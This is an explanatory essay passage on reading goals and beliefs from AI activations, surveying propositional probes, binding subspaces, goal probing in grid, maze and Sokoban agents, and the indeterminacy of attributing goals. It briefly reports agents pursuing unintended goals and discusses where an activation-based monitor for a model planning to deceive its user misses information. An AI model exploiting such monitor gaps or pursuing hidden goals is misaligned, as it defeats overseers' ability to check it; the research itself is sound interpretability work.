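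Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that predict exactly the same results for the original patients. For the new patients, the first model predicts that treatment 1 will work for 80% and treatment 0 for 20%. The second predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. The system will choose treatment 1 if its beliefs match the first model and treatment 0 if they match the second, but nothing it did with the original patients reveals which model it has.

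The behaviour does give an observer some information. Before seeing any data, the observer knows only that the system's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between −1 and 1. The results for the original patients narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8. The range still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice. In other cases the bounds can exclude a choice, and evidence from several environments tightens them.

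The main results assume that the goal is known. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned its own standard of health. If this standard agrees with the intended one for at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the intended standard, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards are related, the range returns to between −1 and 1. They also allow for slightly mistaken beliefs and imperfect choices, both of which loosen the bounds.

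Uncertainty about beliefs and uncertainty about goals therefore make each other worse. Even if the designers of the CoinRun agent were certain that it wanted the coin, they could not predict what it would do in the test levels without knowing which objects it would believe were coins.

### Is there anything to recover?

There may be a fact about what the agent wants that the evidence doesn't reveal. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises the possibility that there is no such fact. It draws on W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs by. The word could mean *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*, and Quine thought that, with suitable adjustments elsewhere in the translation, both would fit everything the stranger was disposed to say. Davidson developed a similar point about beliefs and desires.

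The argument targets Chalmers's idea of a thought log. Suppose the best interpretation of an agent determines its attitudes. If several incompatible interpretations are equally good, then there is no unique set of attitudes to record, and the log's contents depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. For the CoinRun agent, one log might contain the goal of touching the coin and the judgement that the coin is at the far right, while another might contain the goal of moving right and no judgement about the coin. The abstract concludes that we must either give up the idea that interpretation fixes content or find stricter constraints that only one interpretation satisfies.

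Chalmers can reply that his interpreter also has internal evidence. His project is closer to Lewis's than to Davidson's, since it starts from a system's algorithm, weights and activations as well as its behaviour. The internal evidence can rule out interpretations that behaviour alone leaves open. If some pattern of activations tracked the coin in levels where the coin moved around, but altering that pattern never changed where the agent ran, it would be hard to maintain that the agent was running to where it thought the coin was.

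This reply is limited because, according to the abstract, more than one interpretation may survive even when the interpreter considers an agent's "internal organisation". We also need a theory of content to work out which propositions the agent's mechanisms represent. Chalmers himself says that theories based on use often leave many indeterminacies, and that information works less well for abstract concepts. He favours combining the two. This seems promising for the CoinRun agent, where we could use the information that states carry to identify which concern the coin or the wall, and their role in behaviour to identify which steer the agent. It is less clear how the combination would work for a goal such as being fair, because it is hard to say what the relevant state should correlate with.

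A different reply appeals to narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. Chalmers proposes it for another problem, that content often seems to depend on the environment. On a planet where the clear liquid in the seas wasn't H₂O, someone with the same internal states as a person on Earth would have beliefs about a different substance, but both could be described as believing something about "the clear liquid around here". Narrow content would address the worry about history and surroundings, because it would give the identical networks from the two imaginary CoinRun teams the same goal, which seems right. But it doesn't determine which goal that is, so the problem of indeterminacy remains.

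We can also accept some indeterminacy. Skalse and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter if several reward functions fit the data, provided they all lead to the same result in the intended use. The old and new rewards in the chain are interchangeable as long as the discount factor is 0.9. Chalmers similarly suggests that when a model's answer to a question changes with the wording, we treat the model like a person who neither definitely believes something nor definitely doesn't. A thought log could list all the goals that fit and the situations in which they would lead to different behaviour.

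The log would then be closer to a set of predictions with gaps than to a record of thoughts. The gaps would tend to come in unfamiliar situations, where people most need to know what an agent is after. For the CoinRun agent, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to move right" were equally good descriptions until someone moved the coin, even though its weights already determined that it would keep moving right when that happened.

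## How propositional probes work and what they decode

A thought log for the CoinRun agent would need a way to read propositions out of activations. Researchers have built methods of this kind for language models, mostly to decode facts that a text describes rather than the model's goals. The most relevant is the propositional probe, which outputs a whole proposition, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), where the predicate LivesIn names a relation and the brackets contain the things it relates.

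### Earlier probes for facts

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) asked whether a language model keeps track of a situation it reads about. In one of their examples, a chest contains a key and the player picks up the key. The text never says that the chest is now empty, though it must be.

Li and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of two language models, BART and T5, to label propositions such as *the chest contains the key* as true, false or unknown. In text adventure games, the probe labelled every proposition correctly for 95% of objects and pairs of objects with BART, and for 97% with T5. Comparison methods that used no pretrained model reached at most 82%. The gap was smaller for texts about pouring coloured liquids between beakers, where the probe reached about 75% and the comparison methods about 65%. The probe labelled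 a whole situation correctly much less often, in about half of the games and at most 14% of the beaker texts. Changing the activations also changed what the models wrote in predictable ways.

Kenneth Li and his co-workers later trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to decode which tiles were on which squares. Chalmers counts this as decoding propositions too, but he points out that this kind of probing can't find a proposition that nobody anticipated. It also doesn't use the fact that propositions have parts.

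### Finding the words

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, decode propositions from their parts. Each of their passages describes two people, giving each person a name, a country, a food they like and an occupation. There are 60 possible names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which makes 60 × (16 + 41 + 14) = 4,260 possible propositions. They build probes to recognise the 131 names, countries, foods and occupations, and then work out which ones belong together, rather than training a classifier for each proposition.

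The first step uses a domain probe for each of the four categories. The country probe has a direction, *u*, for each country, which is the average activation for that country across many passages minus the average for all countries. For a new activation *Z*, the probe calculates the dot product *u* · *Z* for every country by multiplying the corresponding entries of the two vectors and adding the results. It outputs the country with the largest dot product, or nothing if that dot product is below a threshold.

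A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has separate activations for each token at each layer. Feng and colleagues estimated which tokens and layers mattered most to the model's answers. The information about Italy was mostly in the middle-layer activations for the token "Italy", so the domain probes read layer 20 of 40.

### Finding what belongs together

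After this step, the probe has a list that might contain Carol, Samuel, apples and salmon, but no record of who likes what. The weeds and the humans in Chalmers's example pose the same difficulty. Matching each name with its attributes is called binding.

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had found in 2023 that activations for names and attributes can be split into two parts:

*Z*(Carol) = *f*(Carol) + *b*₀  *Z*(apples) = *f*(apples) + *b*′₀

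The lexical vector *f* depends on the word, while the binding vector *b* depends on which person the word goes with. When a text says that Samuel likes salmon and Carol likes apples, Samuel and salmon have a matched pair of binding vectors, *b*₁ and *b*′₁. If researchers swap the two names' binding vectors, the model answers questions as though Carol liked salmon and Samuel liked apples.

The two halves of a ticket need not look the same, so the probe needs a rule for matching them. Feng and colleagues assume that there is a matrix *H*, a table of numbers, for which *b*ᵀ*Hb*′ is large only when the two binding vectors belong together. They find *H* with a procedure based on the model's own answers:

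1. Average the activations for the first and second names over 200 passages with different names and take the difference. The lexical parts should cancel out, leaving the difference between the two binding vectors. Do the same for the countries.
2. Move both people's binding vectors to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell which country goes with which person, so its probability of a correct answer is about 0.5.
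3. Add a small change *x* to the first name and subtract it from the second. Add *y* to the first country and subtract it from the second.
4. Ask where each person lives, and call the average probability of a correct answer *F*(*x*, *y*).

If *x* and *y* match, the model can tell the pairs apart again and *F* rises above 0.5. Changing only the names leaves *F* at 0.5, because the countries are still indistinguishable. As an invented example with only one direction to move in, suppose *F* = 0.5 + 0.1*xy*. Then *F* is 0.5 when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, and 0.6 when both are 1. When *x* is 1 and *y* is −1, *F* falls to 0.4 because the names now match the wrong countries. Here 0.1 is the second derivative of *F* with respect to *x* and *y*. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of these second derivatives for all directions.

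A standard decomposition then picks out the directions that matter most in *H*. Feng and colleagues keep the top 50 of 5,120 and call them the binding subspace. The similarity of two activations is

*d*(*Z*₁, *Z*₂) = *Z*₁ᵀ*US*²*U*ᵀ*Z*₂

where *U* contains the 50 directions and *S* their strengths. This amounts to giving each activation 50 coordinates, multiplying matching coordinates, weighting each product by its squared strength and adding up the results. The probe reads these activations at layer 15.

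A short lookup algorithm then combines the probes' outputs into propositions. It collects every token the name probe detected. For each country, food or occupation the other probes detected, it finds the name with the highest similarity and outputs the pair.

### One passage from start to finish

In one of the passages, Carol lives in Italy, likes to eat apples and works as a secretary, while Samuel lives in Japan, likes to eat salmon and works as a cleaner. The domain probes should find two names, two countries, two foods and two occupations.

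To see how the probe matches each food to a person, suppose the binding subspace has only two directions, with squared strengths 4 and 1, and Carol's coordinates are (1, 0.2) and Samuel's are (−1, 0.1). These numbers are invented.

| Food | Coordinates | Similarity to Carol | Similarity to Samuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples | (0.9, −0.3) | 4 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.54 | −3.63 |
| salmon | (−0.8, 0.4) | −3.12 | 4 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 3.24 |

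The algorithm pairs apples with Carol and salmon with Samuel. Because apples and salmon are foods, it outputs LikesToEat(Carol, apples) and LikesToEat(Samuel, salmon). It then repeats this for the other categories, adding LivesIn(Carol, Italy), LivesIn(Samuel, Japan), WorksAs(Carol, secretary) and WorksAs(Samuel, cleaner).

### How well it works

Feng and colleagues tested the probe on Tulu-2-13b, a version of the language model Llama 2 further trained to follow instructions. They built the probe from template passages like the one above. For harder tests, they had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the passages as short stories and then translate the stories into Spanish. For comparison, they prompted Tulu with questions about each passage.

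Exact match is the share of passages for which the probe gets all six propositions right and adds no others. The Jaccard index gives partial credit. It is the number of propositions in both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either list.

| Passages | Exact match, probe | Exact match, prompting | Jaccard, probe | Jaccard, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
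| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The two scores for stories are more consistent than they look. If the probe made exactly one mistake in each story it failed on (45% of them), the average Jaccard index would be between about 0.87 and 0.93, depending on the type of mistake. So most failures probably involve only one or two of the six propositions. Still, someone who relied on the probe would have at least one wrong or missing proposition in almost half of the stories.

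Propositional probes need the binding subspace to work. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with 50 random directions, exact match on templates fell to zero and the Jaccard index fell to 0.33. A probe that recognised every word but assigned every attribute to Carol would also get a Jaccard index of 0.33, because three of its six propositions would be correct, and its list and the correct list would together contain nine different propositions.

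The probe is most useful where the model's answers are wrong. When the model was instructed to answer the opposite, its answers became inaccurate but the probe's output stayed almost unchanged, as we would expect if the model represented the passage correctly and then followed the instruction. When the model was trained to answer wrongly in Spanish, the probe seldom got a whole passage right, but it still recovered many of the individual facts. In a third test, Feng and colleagues asked the model about the genders of people in stereotypically male and female occupations. Both the answers and the probe were biased towards the stereotype, the probe much less so. They conclude that some of the bias affects how the model binds genders to occupations, before it answers.

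The probe can only output names, countries, foods and occupations from small, fixed lists, and the researchers had to know the correct propositions for the training passages. They also chose its thresholds partly with validation sets of stories and Spanish translations, so its tuning wasn't entirely independent of these harder kinds of passages.

When a passage describes three people, the similarity measure doesn't clearly separate the second and third, although exchanging their binding vectors still works. The probe also did poorly when a passage introduced Alice and then Bob but described Bob first. It got only 44% of these passages right, compared with 25% for random binding, and in 78% of its failures it assigned both countries to the same person. Tulu itself became unreliable with some unusual orders, so the weakness may be partly in the model's own bindings.

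### Whose liking for apples?

Of the six propositions, only the two about food concern a preference. The preference in LikesToEat(Carol, apples) is Carol's, so the proposition doesn't describe one of Tulu's goals. If the probe's output is correct, Tulu has a state with the content that Carol likes to eat apples.

Tulu's representation that Carol likes apples is supposed to match the passage, and it would be inaccurate if the passage said that Carol likes figs. It has no satisfaction condition, since Tulu isn't trying to make Carol like apples. Feng and colleagues describe it as one of the model's beliefs about the passage. "Belief-like" is a safer description, because the model may only be representing what a story says, much as a reader can follow a novel without believing it.

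The proposition that Carol likes apples also doesn't settle what kind of attitude she has. On Grzankowski's view, liking something is never satisfied or unsatisfied, even though it is true or false that Carol likes apples. A proposition can be about any attitude, including one that isn't directed at a proposition. So even a perfect probe that output Likes(agent, red) would leave open whether the liking has a satisfaction condition.

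In the passages from Feng and colleagues, every food is something that somebody likes, so the researchers gave foods a single predicate, LikesToEat, which the algorithm infers from the category. The probe therefore doesn't decode the relation of liking. If a passage said that Carol is allergic to apples, and the food probe recognised the apples and the similarity measure matched them to Carol, the output would still be LikesToEat(Carol, apples).

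Replacing the names with "the assistant" and "the user" wouldn't make the probe detect the model's own goals. From a passage saying that the assistant wants the key to be in the chest, a larger probe might decode Wants(assistant, key in chest). This would show what the model represents about a character called the assistant. It wouldn't show whether the model itself will do anything about the key, even if the model takes itself to be that character, because people and perhaps models can be wrong about what they want.

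Showing that the decoded state affects behaviour doesn't establish that it is a goal, since beliefs affect behaviour too. Suppose an agent has read the passage about apples and salmon and has to pack Carol's lunch. If researchers exchange the binding vectors, the agent may pack salmon. It would then have a different belief about what Carol likes but the same goal of giving her something she likes. To find that goal, researchers would have to find whatever makes the agent use information about Carol's tastes to choose her lunch. Attempts to probe agents for their goals and plans have to distinguish these from beliefs.

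### Does the probe put the proposition together?

The lookup algorithm that joins Carol to apples runs outside the network, so perhaps the network contains only the parts of the proposition and only the probe assembles them. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant can compare tickets and write a list of who owns which coat, even though no such list existed before.

Any probe trained on labels might score well because of what the probe has learned rather than what the network has learned. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, note that probes sometimes do almost as well on random labels. To separate the two contributions, they compare the probe's score on the real labels with its score on labels from an alternative set of rules that is at least as easy to learn.

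Jin and Rinard trained a language model on short programs for moving a robot around a grid. The model saw each robot's first and last positions but never the ones in between. A probe could decode the positions in between because the model had learned what commands such as "turn right" do, or because the probe had. If the probe does better with the real meanings of the commands than with easier invented ones, the model must account for some of its success. Jin and Rinard conclude from this comparison that the model had learned to represent the hidden positions.

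Further evidence comes from probes that researchers calculate instead of training. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes activations as combinations of fillers and roles, such as "dog" in the role of subject. Researchers can use one such description to calculate separate probes for the subject and the object, and these largely match the accuracy of trained probes. The calculated probes reuse the same vectors for the fillers, which suggests that trained probes also draw on a structure that the network already has. However, the network might not use a structure just because probes can decode it.

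The best evidence that the network itself joins names to countries comes from interventions. Feng and colleagues swapped two people's activations within the binding subspace only. The model then gave each person's country as the other's, but still answered correctly about a third person whose activations they hadn't changed. This worked even though they had found the subspace using passages about only two people. If the probe alone joined names to countries, swapping binding information inside the network shouldn't have changed its answers in this systematic way. The procedure for finding *H* also depends on what changes the network's answers, so the binding subspace meets a condition on use as well as one on information.

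The interventions don't show that the network had already put the proposition together when it finished reading the passage. Feng and colleagues draw on earlier work by Nikhil Prakash and others to describe how a model answers "Where does Bob live?" Around layer 15, the network copies Bob's binding information to the question, and around layer 30, it finds the country with the matching information. The network does run its own lookup, but the one they describe happens in response to the question.

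The experiments are compatible with two views of when the network believed the proposition. If believing a proposition means being ready to use it, the network arguably believed it all along, but if the log should record only a thought whose parts have been combined, it can't record one until the question is asked.

### Relations, roles and changing worlds

More recently, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) begins to address the missing predicate. It uses passages in which each person has several attributes of the same type. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. All four places are cities, so the category "city" no longer reveals how a place is related to a person.

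In two language models with about eight billion weights each, Dai and colleagues could decode the person and relation associated with a city from the city's activations. When they plotted these activations along the two most informative directions, the cities formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. When they moved the activation for a city such as Berlin across this grid, the city's score as an answer was highest in the cell for its original person and relation and fell as the activation moved away. Disturbing the activations along these two directions made the models much less accurate, while doing so along random directions had little effect.

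This makes it less likely that the relation exists only in the probe. A similar method might separate the foods Carol likes from those she is allergic to. But Dai and colleagues number relations by the order in which a passage introduces them, so someone reading the activations would still have to look at the passage to learn that "relation 2" means living somewhere.

When two people could each fill either role, a probe also has to decode who does what to whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) opens with the difference between a model that plans to deceive the user and a user who plans to deceive the model. It examines a proposed monitoring method that reads part of a model's activations as a list of words. On sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, probes on the full activations of three models identified who did what with an accuracy of 0.975 to 0.989.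 Probes on only the word-readable part had an accuracy of 0.573 to 0.587, slightly worse than probes on random parts of the same size. A monitor that read only the words would miss information about who did what that the full activations contain.

When the probes were tested on a pair of people they hadn't trained on, their accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to how the probing was set up. Whatever the cause, the probes had not learned a general marker for the person who acts, so their success on familiar pairs is weak evidence that the network represents roles in a way that carries over to new pairs.

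The interventions also had mixed results. Pushing activations along a direction for role changed whom two of the models named, but had no more effect than control pushes on the difference between sentences with opposite roles. A check on the strength of the edits failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak. In the largest Gemma model, deleting ten word-readable directions at a person's name lowered accuracy about roles from 99% to 74%, whereas deleting random directions did almost no damage specific to roles. Deleting the word-readable directions did no clear role-specific damage in the other two models. Models may therefore differ in whether they use the word-readable part for binding.

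A single model may also bind in several ways. According to Dai and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and co-workers found in 2025 that models use a mixture of positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. A probe that reads binding from only one subspace could miss bindings made by the other mechanisms.

The facts stay the same within each of these passages. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies texts in which the facts change. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then reports that someone has put objects in, taken them out or moved them. It ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box 1 contains the".

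If the model had kept an up-to-date picture of all seven boxes, a probe at that last word should have decoded where each object was. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes were right about the objects the text mentioned less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that decoded only whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tang and colleagues also failed to decode the contents of the affected boxes at the phrases describing each change. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts when it reaches the question and doesn't update a picture of the world as it reads.

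The model also handles removal crudely. When someone in the text takes the jar out of a box, the model attaches a tag to the jar that suppresses it as an answer, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes that the models then made.

These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' earlier success in decoding the state of the chest. Their models, BART and T5, had extra training on the same kinds of text, and in both models the activations for a word can also reflect later sentences. CodeLlama processes text only from left to right. A log made just before the question might therefore have no entry for the contents of Box 1, while one made just after it would, even though nothing in the boxes had changed.

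## Probing agents for their goals

Li and colleagues could train a probe on whether a chest contained a key because the game's program tracked the key. There is no such record of what an agent wants, so researchers who probe an agent for its goals must first decide what to use as labels, and that choice largely determines what the probe can find.

### The labelling problem

A probe for an agent's beliefs can be trained on labels taken from the facts. If an agent is mostly right about where the key is, a probe trained on the key's real position will tend to find whatever the agent uses to represent that position. Chalmers notes that this is hard outside board games and miniature worlds, because somebody has to know whether each proposition is true. Probing for goals is even harder, because knowing whether the key is in the chest doesn't tell us whether the agent wants it there. Chalmers doesn't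 think probing obviously extends to goals when nobody has independent information about them.

Researchers therefore have to train the probe on something else, which they hope goes along with the goal.

| Source of the label | What an accurate probe might have found instead of a goal |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Its representation of the instructions |
| The reward function | Something that coincided with reward, such as the end of a CoinRun level |
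| The agent's later actions | A plan, a forecast or a habit |
| Its choices between two options | A ranking with no point at which it is satisfied |
| What the agent says it wants | Its description of itself, or of a character |

These labels are some evidence of an agent's goal, since an agent that wants something will usually act on it and may well have been told to pursue it. But a probe's high accuracy shows only that the activations predict the label, so we need other evidence that the label matches the goal.

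### Walking to a goal square

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) took their labels from the prompt. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate grids one move at a time. The prompt shows the whole grid as text, with # for a wall, A for the agent and G for the goal, and includes an instruction to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

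The model writes out some reasoning before each move. Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before and just after this reasoning. They trained a probe to use these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or the padding around smaller grids. Running the probe on every square produces a map, which they treat as the model's beliefs about the grid.

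A nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer of computation, labelled about 70% of squares correctly. It did best on 11×11 grids, with 75.7%, where a linear probe managed only 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the design of the linear probe seems enough to explain it. For each label, such a probe computes a score of the form

score = *w* · activations + *ax* + *by*

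where *x* and *y* are the square's coordinates. Different activations raise or lower this score by the same amount for every square. The probe therefore has no way to learn that the goal is in one place in this grid and in another place in the next, however the model stores that information.

The nonlinear probe labelled the true goal square as the goal in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. When Arghal and colleagues kept only the most probable square, it was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even in the largest grids. Overall accuracy fell from 75% before the model's reasoning to 60% after it, perhaps because the activations then related more to the next move than to the layout.

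### Right moves on the wrong map

The decoded maps can help interpret the model's mistakes. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right of the agent, with open floor between them, and the agent moves up. That move is wasted in the true grid, but if the decoded map places the goal one row higher, it is one of the best moves available. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were right in the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

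This goes further than behaviour alone could. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, it could have had either a false belief about coins or a different goal, and a probe could supply separate evidence about the belief. However, 57.9% is hard to judge without a comparison, because some wrong moves would also be right on a map with random errors. In the example above, an error of one square was enough. The figure was also lowest, at 37.4%, in the densest mazes, where the model made the most mistakes.

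If the model acts on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the true grid. But averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were right on the decoded maps and 86.9% were right on the true grids. Arghal and colleagues argue that choosing a single square each for the goal and the agent discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for several candidate positions, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the true grids. Their explanation may be correct, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to fit.

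### What the "goal" label records

In this study, a square was labeled "goal" if the prompt marked it G, and every prompt told the model to reach G. A probe trained on these examples can find a state with the content *G is in row 3, column 4*. Such a state has an accuracy condition, since it would be inaccurate if G were in row 5, but it has no satisfaction condition. Arghal and colleagues call the decoded maps beliefs about the environment, and it would be a mistake to copy "goal: row 3, column 4" from the map into the goals of a thought log.

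Changing the instruction while keeping the grid the same would show whether the probe detects the model's goal or only the location of G. If the model were told to avoid G, it would still need to represent G's location, and the probe would presumably still label that square "goal".

Arghal and colleagues also took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and put them into the original run. Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers at once always did if it was done at the grid tokens or just before the answer. When both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the replacement wasn't simply confusing the model.

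Replacing the activations for the grid in every layer is close to showing the model the other grid. Both runs used the same instruction, so the change affected where the model took things to be, not what it was trying to do. The probe reads one layer just before the reasoning starts, and replacing only that layer's activations at that point had no effect on the move, so the model may not use the information in the form in which the probe finds it.

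A second probe was trained to predict the next ten moves the agent actually made. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time after the model's reasoning and 41.5% before it. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat here because an agent often takes several steps in the same direction, but the activations still seem to contain at least the beginnings of a plan.

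### A key that opens nothing

The study's most suggestive evidence about the model's goals came from its behaviour. In grids where a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

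The second number is based on few moves, because about 97% of the moves in these grids were optimal. Perhaps half of random moves would also bring an agent nearer to the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

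Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that this association competes with the instruction to reach G. If so, the model goes for the key without having been told to. But the prompt for these grids explains keys and doors, and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, so the model might have been misapplying that rule.

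Several kinds of state would fit the result. The model might want to have the key, in which case picking it up satisfies the desire. It might falsely believe that it needs the key to reach G, and then its only goal is the one in the prompt. It might be drawn to keys the way someone who likes red is drawn to red things, without any condition that would satisfy the attraction. Or the symbol K might simply trigger moves towards it. Leaving the explanation of keys out of the prompt would help test whether the model has the false belief.

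The probes couldn't distinguish between these explanations. They had labels for the agent, the goal, walls, open floor and padding, but none for keys. Adding a key label wouldn't distinguish between them either, because it would only show where the model represented the key as being, which is the same under all the explanations.

### Moving the cheese

Intervening on a state is a more direct way to learn what it does. An early example used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When it was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

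Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined activations about halfway through the network. These form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid out like the maze. The researchers looked through the channels by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from other mazes, and checked the network's most likely move at the fork between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

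They could also redirect the agent by manually setting just one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well than putting real cheese there, and worked worse the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of the network's goal. The channels could be described more modestly as representing where the cheese is. Altering them would then be like making the corner of a room smell of cheese, which can redirect a mouse without changing what it wants. On this description, the researchers decoded the cheese's position, and the network's attraction to cheese lies in how later layers use that position.

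Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports the modest description. They recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made it much less likely to head for the cheese. The subtraction might have removed a desire for the cheese or the ability to detect it. After the subtraction, the network often behaved as it did when there was no cheese, though not in every maze. The vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, whereas removing a desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector had no effect on how strongly the network sought the cheese, which would be odd if the vector represented the strength of a desire.

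A vector for the top-right corner is harder to interpret. The researchers calculated it by comparing a maze that had a path to the extreme corner with one that didn't. Adding it drew the network to the corner, and they suggest that the network represents how much priority to give the corner. A priority would be closer to an attitude than a position is. But the vector might only represent whether the corner is reachable, since the two mazes differed in that respect.

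A network this simple may not sharply separate seeing cheese from being drawn to it. The cheese channels have no known use except to influence where the agent goes, so they could be partly instructions, as value estimates could. The network also seemed more likely to choose the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. If the agent wanted to reach the cheese quickly, only the number of steps would matter. Its behavior looks more like an attraction triggered by nearby cheese than a desire for the proposition *I have reached the cheese* to be true.

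### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent planned even though it had learned the game without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

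The probes' labels came from what the agent did later. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, with "never" as a possible label for both. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, and did much better than a similar probe given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate if the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

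Labels of this kind can't show whether the agent has an intention that guides its actions or only a forecast of them. To find out, Bush and colleagues built levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as "never" and the first step as the start of the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99% of tests, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random vectors. Making it push a box the long way worked less often, in 56 to 81% of tests, compared with 4 to 32% for random vectors.

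The agent changed its route to match the edited states, which is the direction of fit of an intention. If the states had only been forecasts, the edit would have made them false and the agent would have stayed on the short route. This is the clearest case in these experiments of states with satisfaction conditions. For example, the state for one square is satisfied if the next box to leave that square goes to the right.

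However, a plan is not the same as the goal it serves. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the agent went on to solve the level. Successful edits therefore changed how the agent got the boxes to the targets, while something else kept it working towards that goal.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in an agent of the same type. They could read its plans without probes, because 59 of its 96 channels correspond directly to future movements of the boxes or the agent. Eight others mark the positions of things on the board, mainly targets. Altering the movement channels could make the agent take a different action in 88.1% of 10,000 tests. Wiping what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by only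 10.5%. The target channels could still be important, because the agent sees the board again at every step and can recompute where the targets are.

The agent plans routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Its weights start short stretches of route next to the boxes and targets, then extend them. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked stretch and erase it, so another route can replace it. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 enabled the agent to solve a level on a 40×40 board, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

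Taufeeque and colleagues report no channel that represents the proposition that every box is on a target, which is the goal one would naturally attribute to this agent. The channels they could interpret represent objects and movements, and the weights make the movements lead to targets by extending routes backwards from the targets. The 21 channels they couldn't interpret might still contain such a representation. If they don't, either the goal is one of the dormant attitudes that Chalmers locates in a network's weights, or the agent has a value-like disposition that produces plans without representing their overall purpose. In either case, the belief-desire-action principle implies that the agent wants the boxes on the targets, because its actions bring this about. The principle gives the right prediction for ordinary levels, but that isn't evidence that anyone has decoded the goal.

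### Features that nobody labelled in advance

Some methods for studying language models don't require researchers to choose labels in advance. Chalmers discusses sparse auto-encoders, networks trained to reproduce another network's activations through a middle layer in which only a few units are active at once. Researchers applied one with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning. Someone still has to interpret each unit afterwards, and in this case Claude did so.

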